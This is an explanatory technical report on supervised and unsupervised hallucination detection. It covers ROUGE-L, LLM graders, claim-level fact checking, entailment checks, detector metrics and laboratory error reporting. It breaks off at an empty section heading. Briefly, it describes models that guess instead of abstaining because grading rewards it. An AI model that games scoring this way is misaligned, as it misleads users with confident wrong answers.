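# Supervised and unsupervised detection of hallucinations in language model outputs

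## What is being detected, and two meanings of "supervised"

Hallucination detection means judging whether a language model's response contains content that is false or unsupported by the source it should rely on. Large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluently whether or not the content is true, which makes their errors hard to spot. Older language models often produced plain nonsense when they went wrong, as Alansari and Luqman observe in *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), so readers could notice the errors without a special tool.

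A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then runs again on the slightly longer text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

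$$P(t_1,\dots,t_m)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

A three-token answer whose tokens had probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 therefore has probability 0.36. Because the procedure draws tokens at random, the same question can get a different answer on the next attempt. The model computes the probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token.

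No step in this loop compares a statement with the world. Most models give every string some positive probability, so they have some chance of producing a false one. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model which predicts text well should hallucinate at some rate even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) identifies another cause in how developers train and grade models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, so developers who optimise for tests like that should expect models that guess.

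### False, or unsupported by the source

The word "hallucination" covers two faults that need different checks. A failure of factuality is a claim that is false whatever documents the user supplied, such as "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah" (the capital is Riyadh). A failure of faithfulness is a mismatch with a particular source, such as an article the model had to summarise. In one of Alansari and Luqman's examples, the source states that plastic pollution harms marine life, and the model, asked about those harms, answers that it disrupts recycling in cities. The source contains nothing about recycling, so the answer is unfaithful even if it is true.

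Researchers also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. Extrinsic hallucinations can be true. Alansari and Luqman describe a response that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the source. A checker using a good encyclopaedia might accept that sentence, but one using only the source should flag it. Conversely, when the source is wrong, a faithful summary repeats the error. A detector's accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is clear whether an error was defined as a departure from the source or as a false statement.

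Researchers also disagree about whether a hedged wrong answer is a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. Many detectors measure uncertainty, so they easily flag answers like "I'm not sure, but maybe 1912". A benchmark that counts such answers as hallucinations will make those detectors look better at catching confident falsehoods than they are.

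### Errors that change and errors that repeat

Some wrong answers are arbitrary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, even though only the random seed, the number that starts off the sampling, has changed. They call this a confabulation, a fluent claim that is both wrong and sensitive to irrelevant details. They distinguish it from a consistent error, an answer that is wrong every time, for instance because the training data contained a common misconception.

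The distinction matters because a whole family of detectors looks for disagreement among repeated answers, and a consistent error produces none.

"Confabulation" also has nearly the opposite meaning in some recent work. Kim and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that persist under every rephrasing and sampling setting they try, and use "semantic illusion" for errors that some rephrasing corrects. They base this on the clinical term, which means false accounts that fill a gap in memory. Other recent work, such as *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), still uses "confabulation" for arbitrary, mutually inconsistent answers, as this report does from here on.

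Kim and colleagues' experiment shows how much the size of each class depends on the prompt. They took questions that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had got wrong, and asked them again in about ten paraphrases. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of these questions drew confident wrong answers under every variant. When the instructions also invited the model to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share of questions with no right answer but at least one expression of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A single hedged reply moves a question from the first class to the second, so the fall does not mean that the models had stopped asserting those falsehoods under the original wording.

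### Supervised by a reference, or supervised by labels

In machine learning, a supervised method learns from examples labelled with the correct output. Most papers on hallucination detection use the word this way. Farquhar and colleagues call their method unsupervised because it needs no labelled examples of confabulations, and they contrast it with methods that learn patterns from such examples. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) draws the same contrast, crediting unsupervised detection with avoiding costly annotation and the limited generalisation of supervised detectors.

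In the other sense, "supervised" means that ground truth is available. This usage has a precedent in the evaluation of machine-written summaries, which are usually compared with summaries written by people. *Hone as You Read* (2021), a paper on interactive summarisation, describes unsupervised evaluation as evaluation "without using gold-standards". By that usage, comparing an output with a known answer is supervised even if it involves no training.

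The same method can be supervised in one sense and unsupervised in the other. *Hone as You Read* includes a scoring function trained on human ratings under its heading for unsupervised evaluation, although most hallucination researchers would call that function supervised. *SUPERT* (2020) classifies methods more carefully, placing a function fitted to 2,500 human ratings of 500 summaries under "annotation-based" evaluation, separate from both reference-based and unsupervised methods.

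Practical guides for application developers also organise the subject around ground truth. Evidently AI, which makes evaluation software, divides methods into reference-based and reference-free, and Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps* makes essentially the same division. These terms are less ambiguous than "supervised" and "unsupervised". A reference-based check compares the response with a known answer, a source document or retrieved evidence at the time of judging, whereas a supervised detector has parameters fitted to past responses labelled as correct or hallucinated.

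The two properties are independent, so there are four combinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) describes both reference-based examples below, and Farquhar and colleagues tested both reference-free ones.

| | Not trained on labelled responses | Trained on labelled responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference at the moment of judging** | FActScore: splits a response into small factual claims and scores each against a knowledge base | HHEM: a classifier trained to judge whether a text is faithful to its source |
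| **No reference at the moment of judging** | Semantic entropy: samples several answers and measures how far their meanings disagree | Embedding regression: a classifier trained to predict from the model's final hidden state whether its answer is correct |

In ordinary speech, "supervised" could refer to the top row, where the detector has evidence, or to the right-hand column, where it has labels. A finding that supervised detection beat unsupervised detection could therefore show the value of having evidence or the value of having labels, depending on which meaning is intended.

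A few methods do not fit neatly into the grid. One asks the model for the probability that a proposed answer is true, after showing it a few solved examples in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues call this method supervised "in-context" because it uses labelled examples without fitting any parameters to them.

### Where the labels come from

The top row and the right-hand column are also connected in practice, because reference-based checks supply the labels for supervised detectors. A developer takes a set of questions with known answers, runs the model on them, and has each response compared with its reference answer by people, a program, or an LLM grader (a language model instructed to judge a response). Each response is labeled correct or hallucinated. The developer fits a detector to predict the label from something available without the reference, such as a hidden state, then runs it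 on new questions whose answers nobody has looked up.

Industry practice divides the work similarly, even where nobody trains a detector. Langfuse recommends running experiments against reference answers before each release, then using a reference-free LLM grader on a sample of live traffic. The grader checks each response against the input and context recorded with it. That context can include a retrieved document, which is a reference in the sense defined above, so Langfuse's "reference-free" means only that there is no known right answer.

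Mistakes in comparing a model's answer with the reference answer produce wrong labels. One of Farquhar and colleagues' test questions asks when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The reference answer is 1998, and the model's answer is 1 October 1998. A program that required an exact match would mark this answer as a hallucination, and a detector trained on many such labels would partly learn to flag differences in format.

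Unsupervised detectors do not escape labels entirely either. Building one takes no labels, but finding out how often it is right does.

### How much of the model a method needs

Methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. Some need only text, though many of these need several responses to the same question. Others need the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it produced, usually handled as logarithms called logprobs. The most demanding need internal signals, such as hidden states or attention patterns.

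Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis (2026) reviewed 50 studies of detection without a supplied source document in *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*. They counted 34 methods that work from outputs alone and 16 that need token probabilities or model internals. They attribute the imbalance to the most capable models being available mainly through commercial APIs, which do not expose weights or hidden states. Hidden-state methods therefore require an open-weight model such as Llama or Mistral.

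Token probabilities are the doubtful case. A user of a closed commercial model should now normally count on getting text only:

- **OpenAI.** A March 2026 thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." There are exceptions. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user obtained them from both models by setting the reasoning effort to "none", and lost them again on asking for output in a fixed structure.
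- **Google.** A user's post from 2026, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.
- **Anthropic.** In documentation for using Claude through OpenAI's software library, Anthropic listed the logprobs field as ignored.

Forum posts are weak evidence about any model other than the one the user tried. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, parameter support can differ by model, so it is worth sending a test request before choosing a method that depends on particular parameters.

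A detection method can sometimes be adapted to a model with restricted access. GPT-4 did not expose its output probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their study, so they devised a version of semantic entropy that counts how many sampled answers share each meaning. On the open models where they could test both versions, it performed about as well as the one that uses probabilities. Detectors trained on labels can also work without internal access. *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on scores of how consistent a model's responses are with one another.

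### Measuring how good a detector is

Most detectors output a score, with higher values meaning that a hallucination is more likely. Take ten responses, four of them hallucinated, and a detector that gives these scores:

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
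| Hallucinated? | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

To act on the scores, someone has to pick a threshold. At a threshold of 0.45, the detector flags five responses, A to E, three of which are hallucinated. **Precision** is the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated, here 3/5 or 60%. **Recall** is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector flags, here 3/4 or 75%, because it misses H. If the application withholds the flagged responses, four of the remaining five are correct, compared with six out of ten before.

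Moving the threshold trades precision against recall. At 0.75 the detector flags only A and B, so precision is 100% and recall is 50%. At 0.15 it flags eight responses, including all four hallucinations, so precision is 50% and recall is 100%. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of responses that are hallucinated, so the same detector's precision can drop sharply in a setting where hallucinations are rarer.

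**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. A and B each outscore all six correct responses, D outscores five, and H outscores only I and J. That puts 6 + 6 + 5 + 2 = 19 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. A random detector would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would get 1.

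**Calibration** is how accurate the scores are as probabilities. In a calibrated detector, about 70% of the responses that score around 0.7 are hallucinated. Ten responses are far too few for a real test, but they can illustrate the calculation. The five highest scores average 0.70, and 60% of those responses are hallucinated. The five lowest average 0.20, and 20% of those responses are hallucinated. Halving every score would not change the order, so AUROC would still be 0.79, but the top five would average 0.35 against an actual rate of 60%. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean that a score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance of error.

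The language model itself can also be well or badly calibrated. It is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are correct. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes models as systematically overestimating their chance of being correct, but Müller and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Those formats offer only a few options, so good calibration on them may not carry over to free-form answers. Müller and colleagues add that calibration is a property of the model's internal probabilities, which users do not automatically see.

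## Comparing a response with a reference

In a reference-based check, a person or program chooses a unit to judge (a whole answer, a sentence or a single claim), obtains a reference for it, compares the two, and labels the unit based on the result. Researchers also use these labels to train and test other kinds of detector, so mistakes in the check affect those detectors' published accuracy.

The right unit to compare with the reference depends mostly on the length of the response. For a question with a one-word answer, the whole response will do. A 300-word biography might contain thirty claims, two of them false, and a single label for the whole text would hide either the errors or the 28 true claims. Judging each sentence is a compromise between labeling the whole text and labeling each claim, but a sentence often contains both a true claim and a false one.

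### Exact match and word overlap

The strictest comparison is exact match. A program converts both texts to lower case, strips the punctuation, and accepts the response only if the two strings are then identical. This is fast and always gives the same result for the same pair of texts, but it rejects any correct answer in a different form, such as the full BSkyB launch date in the example above.

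ROUGE-L is more forgiving. Chin-Yew Lin introduced the ROUGE family of metrics in 2004 to score machine-written summaries, and researchers later borrowed it for question answering. ROUGE-L looks for the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $L$ words, the response has $m$ words and the reference has $n$, then

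$$P=\frac{L}{m},\qquad R=\frac{L}{n},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

$P$ and $R$ are the precision and recall of words, not of flagged responses. Hallucination researchers usually label a response as hallucinated if $F$ is below 0.3.

Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The texts share one word, so $F = 2/(6+1) \approx 0.29$, and the rule marks a correct answer as a hallucination. If the reference is "born on 4 March 1921" and the model answers "born on 4 March 1912", four of the five words match in order, so $F = 8/10 = 0.8$, and the rule accepts the wrong date. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors, because any threshold low enough to accept the first answer also accepts the second.

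The formula penalizes long responses. When the reference is a single word, a response of $m$ words that contains it scores $2/(m+1)$, so every response of six words or more fails. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a model that answers a question about *Pride and Prejudice* with a twelve-word sentence ending in the right year, 1813, and scores about 0.15. The paper identifies such length penalties as ROUGE's most frequent error. In two of its other examples, "elevation" scores 0 against the reference "relief", a synonym when describing what a topographic map shows, because they share no words, while "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against "24 episodes" and passes.

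### LLM graders

An LLM grader assesses a response by its meaning instead of counting words. Its prompt contains the question, the reference answer, the response and labelling instructions, usually with worked examples. The prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. In one of its examples, the question is about the names of Barack Obama's children and the reference is "Malia and Sasha". The answer "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is graded incorrect, and "I don't know" is graded not attempted.

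Researchers must then decide how to label unattempted answers. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations. In one of its settings, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 924 of 4,150 questions, so more than a fifth of that dataset is labelled "hallucinated" even though the model asserted nothing. A detector that recognizes refusals well would score well on that dataset.

Automatic grading allows experiments that would be too large for people to grade. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with and without extended reasoning. They asked ten questions per fact and collected eight responses per question in each mode. LLM graders marked the roughly 4.5 million responses.

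To find out whether a grader can be trusted, researchers have people label a sample of the same responses. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If two people each labeled a random 90% of responses correct, they would agree on 82% of all responses, and their kappa would be 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

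On short factual answers with a clear reference, good model graders agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. For *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two annotators labelled 400 answers from five datasets without seeing the labels from the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The grader's kappa was 0.97 with one annotator and 0.93 with the other, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.95. Gemini had also written half of the answers, but it agreed with the annotators about as well on those as on GPT-4o's. The annotators agreed least on HotpotQA, with a kappa of 0.85. Its questions require combining several facts, and the paper attributes the lower agreement to ambiguous reference answers.

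Disagreements between the grader and human raters were more one-sided on legal questions. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the grader matched human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The grader rejected 10.8% of all answers that people accepted, often because they were accurate but less specific than the reference, and it accepted 0.9% that people rejected. It rejected 37.9% of answers in total, so people considered more than a quarter of the answers it labeled "incorrect" to be correct. A detector trained on those labels would partly learn to flag vagueness.

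A small validation sample can make a grader look more reliable than it is. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a test of answers about the EU AI Act, reports that a human reviewer agreed with the grader in all 50 sampled cases. The grader had marked each answer three times, and its verdicts differed between runs in two of the 50 cases. If the sample had included the other verdict in both cases, agreement would have been 96%. Even 50 agreements out of 50 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 6%.

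Graders also have difficulty distinguishing answers from abstentions. In *Over-Searching*, a person and the default grader, GPT-4o mini, agreed on whether a response was an abstention only 84% of the time. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the grader labeled the response an abstention and the person did not.

All these tests depend heavily on the reference. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that graders without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

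### How the labels change a detector's score

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., August 2025) compared ROUGE-L and an LLM grader with human judgement, then measured how much the choice between the two changed the apparent accuracy of existing detectors.

For the human study they took 200 answers by Mistral 7B to questions from NQ-Open, a dataset built from real Google searches. They deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L, with the 0.3 threshold, and the grader, GPT-4o mini, disagreed. Three annotators labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and the researchers counted refusals as incorrect. The annotators agreed well with each other, with a kappa of 0.80. Measured against their consensus, the two automatic methods did as follows at identifying hallucinations:

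| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM grader | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |

These figures fit the following counts. People judged 70 of the 200 answers to be hallucinated, and each method caught 67 of them. The grader also flagged 24 correct answers, while ROUGE-L flagged 100 correct ones. One passage describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, but the paper's table shows the opposite.

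The sample inflates the methods' error rates because it contains extra disagreements, and whenever two methods disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them must be wrong. On randomly chosen answers, ROUGE-L would probably have a lower error rate, and the grader might too. The study also covers only one model and one dataset.

Next, the researchers scored several reference-free detectors twice, first using ROUGE-L to decide which answers were hallucinated and then using the grader. The table gives some of the resulting AUROCs, averaged over three question-answering datasets. Perplexity measures how little probability the model assigned to its own words, and EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled answers spread. The last row scores each response by its length alone, which is not a real detection method.

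| Detector | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral 7B, grader labels | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L labels | Llama 3.1 8B, grader labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Response length | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |

The largest fall for a published detector was on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where perplexity's score went from 0.852 to 0.584, not far above chance. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

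The effect was much weaker for Llama, and perplexity and semantic entropy gained slightly. Answer format seems to explain much of the difference. When the prompt contained no example answers, ROUGE-L accepted only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, while the grader accepted 39.0%. Adding five examples in the short form of the references narrowed the gap to 20.9% against 35.8%. For Llama, the examples made the two rates nearly equal, at 28.1% and 29.2%.

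Under ROUGE-L labels, response length beat every published detector in the test. This is almost inevitable because $F$ falls as the response gets longer, so ROUGE-L labels long answers as hallucinations, and any score that rises with length will predict those labels. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so length probably explains much of its apparent accuracy. The researchers also duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding content. After four repetitions, the measured AUROC on NQ-Open had risen from 0.852 to 0.964.

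Answer length was still somewhat useful for detecting hallucinations under the grader's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. With examples in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers scored 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy, 0.694 for EigenScore and 0.635 for perplexity. A new detector should therefore have to outperform answer length before anyone uses it.

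More sophisticated similarity scores did not solve the problem. The researchers also tried BERTScore, which compares vector representations of the words, and SummaC, which uses an entailment model. Without examples in the prompt, both ranked answers less consistently with the grader's labels than ROUGE-L did. For Llama, the AUROC against those labels was 0.769 for BERTScore, 0.782 for SummaC and 0.878 for ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L evidently ranks answers better than its performance at the standard threshold suggests.

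### Splitting long responses into claims

The standard way to check a long response is to split it into claims and look each one up. For example, a language model splits the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" into four claims: Curie was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won two Nobel Prizes, and both were in physics. A search finds evidence for each claim, and a second model call judges whether the evidence supports it. Curie's second prize was in chemistry, so the last claim fails and the sentence scores 3/4.

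FActScore (2023) established this pattern with a fixed knowledge base. SAFE (2024) replaced the knowledge base with web search. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), an LLM agent sends search queries for each fact and judges the fact against the results. Later methods address specific weaknesses. VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence, which leaves out opinions and advice. DnDScore adds the missing context to claims that can't be understood alone, such as "She won it twice". FaStFact extracts claims from larger chunks of text and uses longer passages of evidence, because search engine snippets often omit the relevant sentence.

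VeriScore is a reference-based check because it retrieves evidence before judging a response. *ElementCheck* calls it "reference-free", presumably because nobody has to supply a document.

Searching for every claim is slow, so several recent systems skip the search when the verifying model is already confident. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes one such pipeline, with GPT-5.4 as the verifier. If the model's confidence in a claim reaches 0.995, the pipeline labels the claim immediately. Otherwise it searches for evidence before deciding. *EAVer* (2026) gives the whole job to a single agent, which works as follows:

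1. It copies out the claims and rates its confidence in each as high, medium or low.
2. It groups the claims by the person, place or thing they concern.
3. If it has high confidence in every claim in a group, it labels them all without searching.
4. Otherwise it runs a search for the group, writes a short memo on what it found, and then labels each claim.

A collection of 1,447 of these runs contains 19,334 claim decisions, or about 13 per response, and far fewer searches. When the verifier skips the search, it no longer checks the claim against a reference, so a false claim will pass if the verifier assigns it high confidence. The same error may well have led the first model to write the claim.

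Splitting a response into claims seems to work well, at least on encyclopaedic text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. Only one claim misstated the response, although 13 others (3.2%) needed surrounding context to make sense. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) warns that models also produce redundant claims and empty ones, such as "2025 is a date". Redundant claims require extra retrieval, and empty claims that pass verification raise a response's average score without making the response more accurate.

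Some systems avoid a second model call by comparing embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores a claim $c$ in the answer to a question $x$ as

$$R(c)=\max_{d\in D}\,\big[\,\mathrm{sim}(x,d)\;\mathrm{sim}(c,d)\,\big]_+$$

where $D$ is the set of retrieved documents, sim is the similarity of two embeddings, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. A claim scores well if some document is close to both the question and the claim. That is cheap to compute, but it measures closeness of topic more than truth. A sentence with the wrong birth year is about the same subject as one with the right year, so the transposed date that fooled ROUGE-L is likely to score well here too.

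### Checking a response against its source document

When the user supplies a document, as in summarisation, that document is the reference, and an entailment model can check directly whether the response is faithful to it. The model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probabilities that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which the source is the premise and each claim from the response is a hypothesis.

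Suppose a source states that a museum opened in 1932. The claim "the museum opened in the 1930s" follows from it, "the museum opened in 1923" contradicts it, and "the museum is popular with children" is neutral. A faithfulness check flags the last two. Checkers often split a long source into passages, score the claim against each one, and keep the highest entailment score. This can fail when the evidence is spread across passages. If one passage gives the opening year as 1932 and another mentions that the museum closed 87 years later, neither passage alone implies that it closed in 2019.

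The alternative is a classifier fine-tuned for the task, such as HHEM. Its developers start with a general language model and train it on pairs of texts labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The classifier then gives each new pair a single score. Müller and colleagues point out that both these classifiers and LLM graders inherit the weaknesses of the model they use, and need to be checked against human judgments before anyone relies on them.

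*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that uses a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer students' questions about policy from retrieved documents. Human raters and GPT-5.4, which had the same passages as the chatbot, scored its answers for groundedness from 0 to 2. The average scores were almost identical, at 1.63 from people and 1.67 from GPT-5.4, but the kappa, in a version that gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.40. On correctness, GPT-5.4 gave higher average scores than the human raters (1.44 against 1.24), and the kappa fell to 0.14.

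Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that a grader labels individual answers correctly. If a grader is too harsh on half the responses and too lenient on the other half, its average can be right while most of its labels are wrong. Such a grader might be adequate for tracking a system's overall quality over time, but not for deciding which answers to withhold.

Cherif found a worse failure on four very small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the six detectors, including an LLM judge, gave higher hallucination scores to correct responses than to wrong ones. Reversing the scores fixes the direction, but labelled responses are needed to discover that the scores should be reversed.

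### How laboratories count factual errors

The companies that build the largest models combine claim-level checking with web search. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), describes tests on three sets of prompts. The first represents fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, the second consists of conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An LLM grader with web access looks for factual errors in each response.

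OpenAI reports both the percentage of claims that contain an error and the percentage of responses that contain at least one, and the two can differ greatly. According to Aigazine, a news site, the system card for GPT-5.2 Thinking gave error rates of 0.8% by claim and 5.8% by response. If errors were independent across claims, a response with $k$ claims would contain at least one error with probability $1-(1-0.008)^k$, which reaches 5.8% between seven and eight claims. If errors instead cluster in a few responses, the same figures would fit responses with more claims.

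On the August tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three prompt sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the high-stakes prompts and by about 30% on the others. OpenAI deliberately chose hard prompts and warns that the rates do not represent ordinary use.

The card's section on hallucinations doesn't report how often the grader agrees with people, which makes these percentages hard to interpret. Suppose a new model cuts the true share of faulty responses from 10% to 4%, and the grader catches 80% of faulty responses but also flags 5% of sound ones. The measured rates would be 12.5% and 8%, so a 60% reduction would look like a 36% reduction. Grader errors can also make a new model look better than it is. If the grader shares the new model's misconceptions more than the old model's, it will miss more of the new model's mistakes.

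*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark, part of which compares responses with lists of facts. People wrote a list of relevant facts for each of about 1,500 questions about images and marked which were essential. A grader then judges whether the response covers the essential facts and whether it avoids contradicting the list, the image or common knowledge. A response must pass both tests to count as accurate. In one example, the response covered every essential fact about a mural but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white on the mural, when it was in black underneath.

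The grader caught 78% of the responses that human annotators said contained a contradiction, and the annotators agreed with 63% of its contradiction flags. It also caught 83% of the responses they judged inadequate in coverage, and they agreed with 65% of those flags. Questions about images may be harder to grade than questions about text, so we can't infer from these figures how accurate OpenAI's grader is, but they do show that a leading laboratory's grader can be wrong often enough to matter.

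FACTS also tests whether long answers stick to a supplied document. In the original version of that test, Google DeepMind (2024) used three models as graders, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to limit the bias a grader might have towards models from its own family.

A later OpenAI release shows how unstable these rates can be. OpenAI's post announcing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies of the page to show that this figure changed to 2% within hours and then back to 4.2%. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test run, but a few points is as large as Astra's entire rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and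 Mike Hardy complained that the system card did not state how many items the test contained.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a narrower measure that should be easier to grade. For conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, OpenAI records whether the new model makes any error and, separately, whether it repeats the flagged one. To check for a repeat, the grader only has to look for the flagged error rather than search the whole response for unknown ones, but the user may have been wrong to flag it.

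For questions that a model answers from memory, Anthropic counts correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions separately, then combines them in a net score that rises with correct answers and falls with incorrect ones. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 would have ranked higher on plain accuracy, which rewards guessing in the way Kalai and colleagues criticise.

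### When the reference is at fault

Even a perfect comparison gives wrong labels if the reference is wrong. *SimpleQA* required two people to agree on every answer and included only questions whose answers should not change over time, yet its estimated error rate is still about 3%. Older datasets have no such protection against change. A checker using a reference from 2019, which gives Elizabeth II as the British monarch, would label "Charles III" as a hallucination.

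References can also be too narrow. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* notes that they can miss correct answers that are less specific, or that cover only part of a question with many answers. If a question asks for a novel by Jane Austen and the reference lists only *Emma*, a grader that follows the reference strictly will reject *Persuasion*. Some researchers let the grader overrule the reference. The grading instructions in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) include a "World Knowledge Override" to be used sparingly, and the grader was 92% accurate on short answers and 94% accurate on long ones. An override lets the grader accept correct answers that a bad reference would reject, but it also lets the grader's own factual errors affect the grades.

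Retrieval adds another source of error. A search for a person with a common name may return someone else's biography, and a true claim will then appear to conflict with the evidence. A false claim will appear to have support if a popular website repeats it. A pipeline that uses only the top five results for each claim is unlikely to find better sources that disagree.

The most common misreading is to treat "unsupported" as "false". The verifier in *Conformal Factuality Control* has four labels: supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual. Only "non-factual" means the claim is wrong, but the system treats irrelevant and unverifiable claims as unsupported too. Many checkers use only two labels, supported and unsupported, which don't distinguish false claims from other unsupported ones.

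This matters most when a model is usually right. If five of 100 claims are false, and a search finds support for 90% of the true claims and none of the false ones, the checker flags the five false claims along with nine or ten true ones. Only about a third of the flagged claims are then false. All the flags might be useful for a summary that must stay within its source, but most would be false alarms for a factual answer, and a user who saw every flagged claim labeled "incorrect" would soon learn to ignore the label.

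Sometimes no suitable reference exists. Müller and colleagues observe that most open-ended advice, reasoning and forecasting therefore cannot be checked against evidence.

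## Detecting errors from the model's own answers

A detector without a reference can use the model's own output. The methods that need the least compute use the token probabilities of one response. Others ask a language model whether the response is correct, or sample more answers to the same question and measure their agreement. All of these methods measure some form of uncertainty, so they work only to the extent that a model's wrong answers are more uncertain than its right ones.

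### Token probabilities

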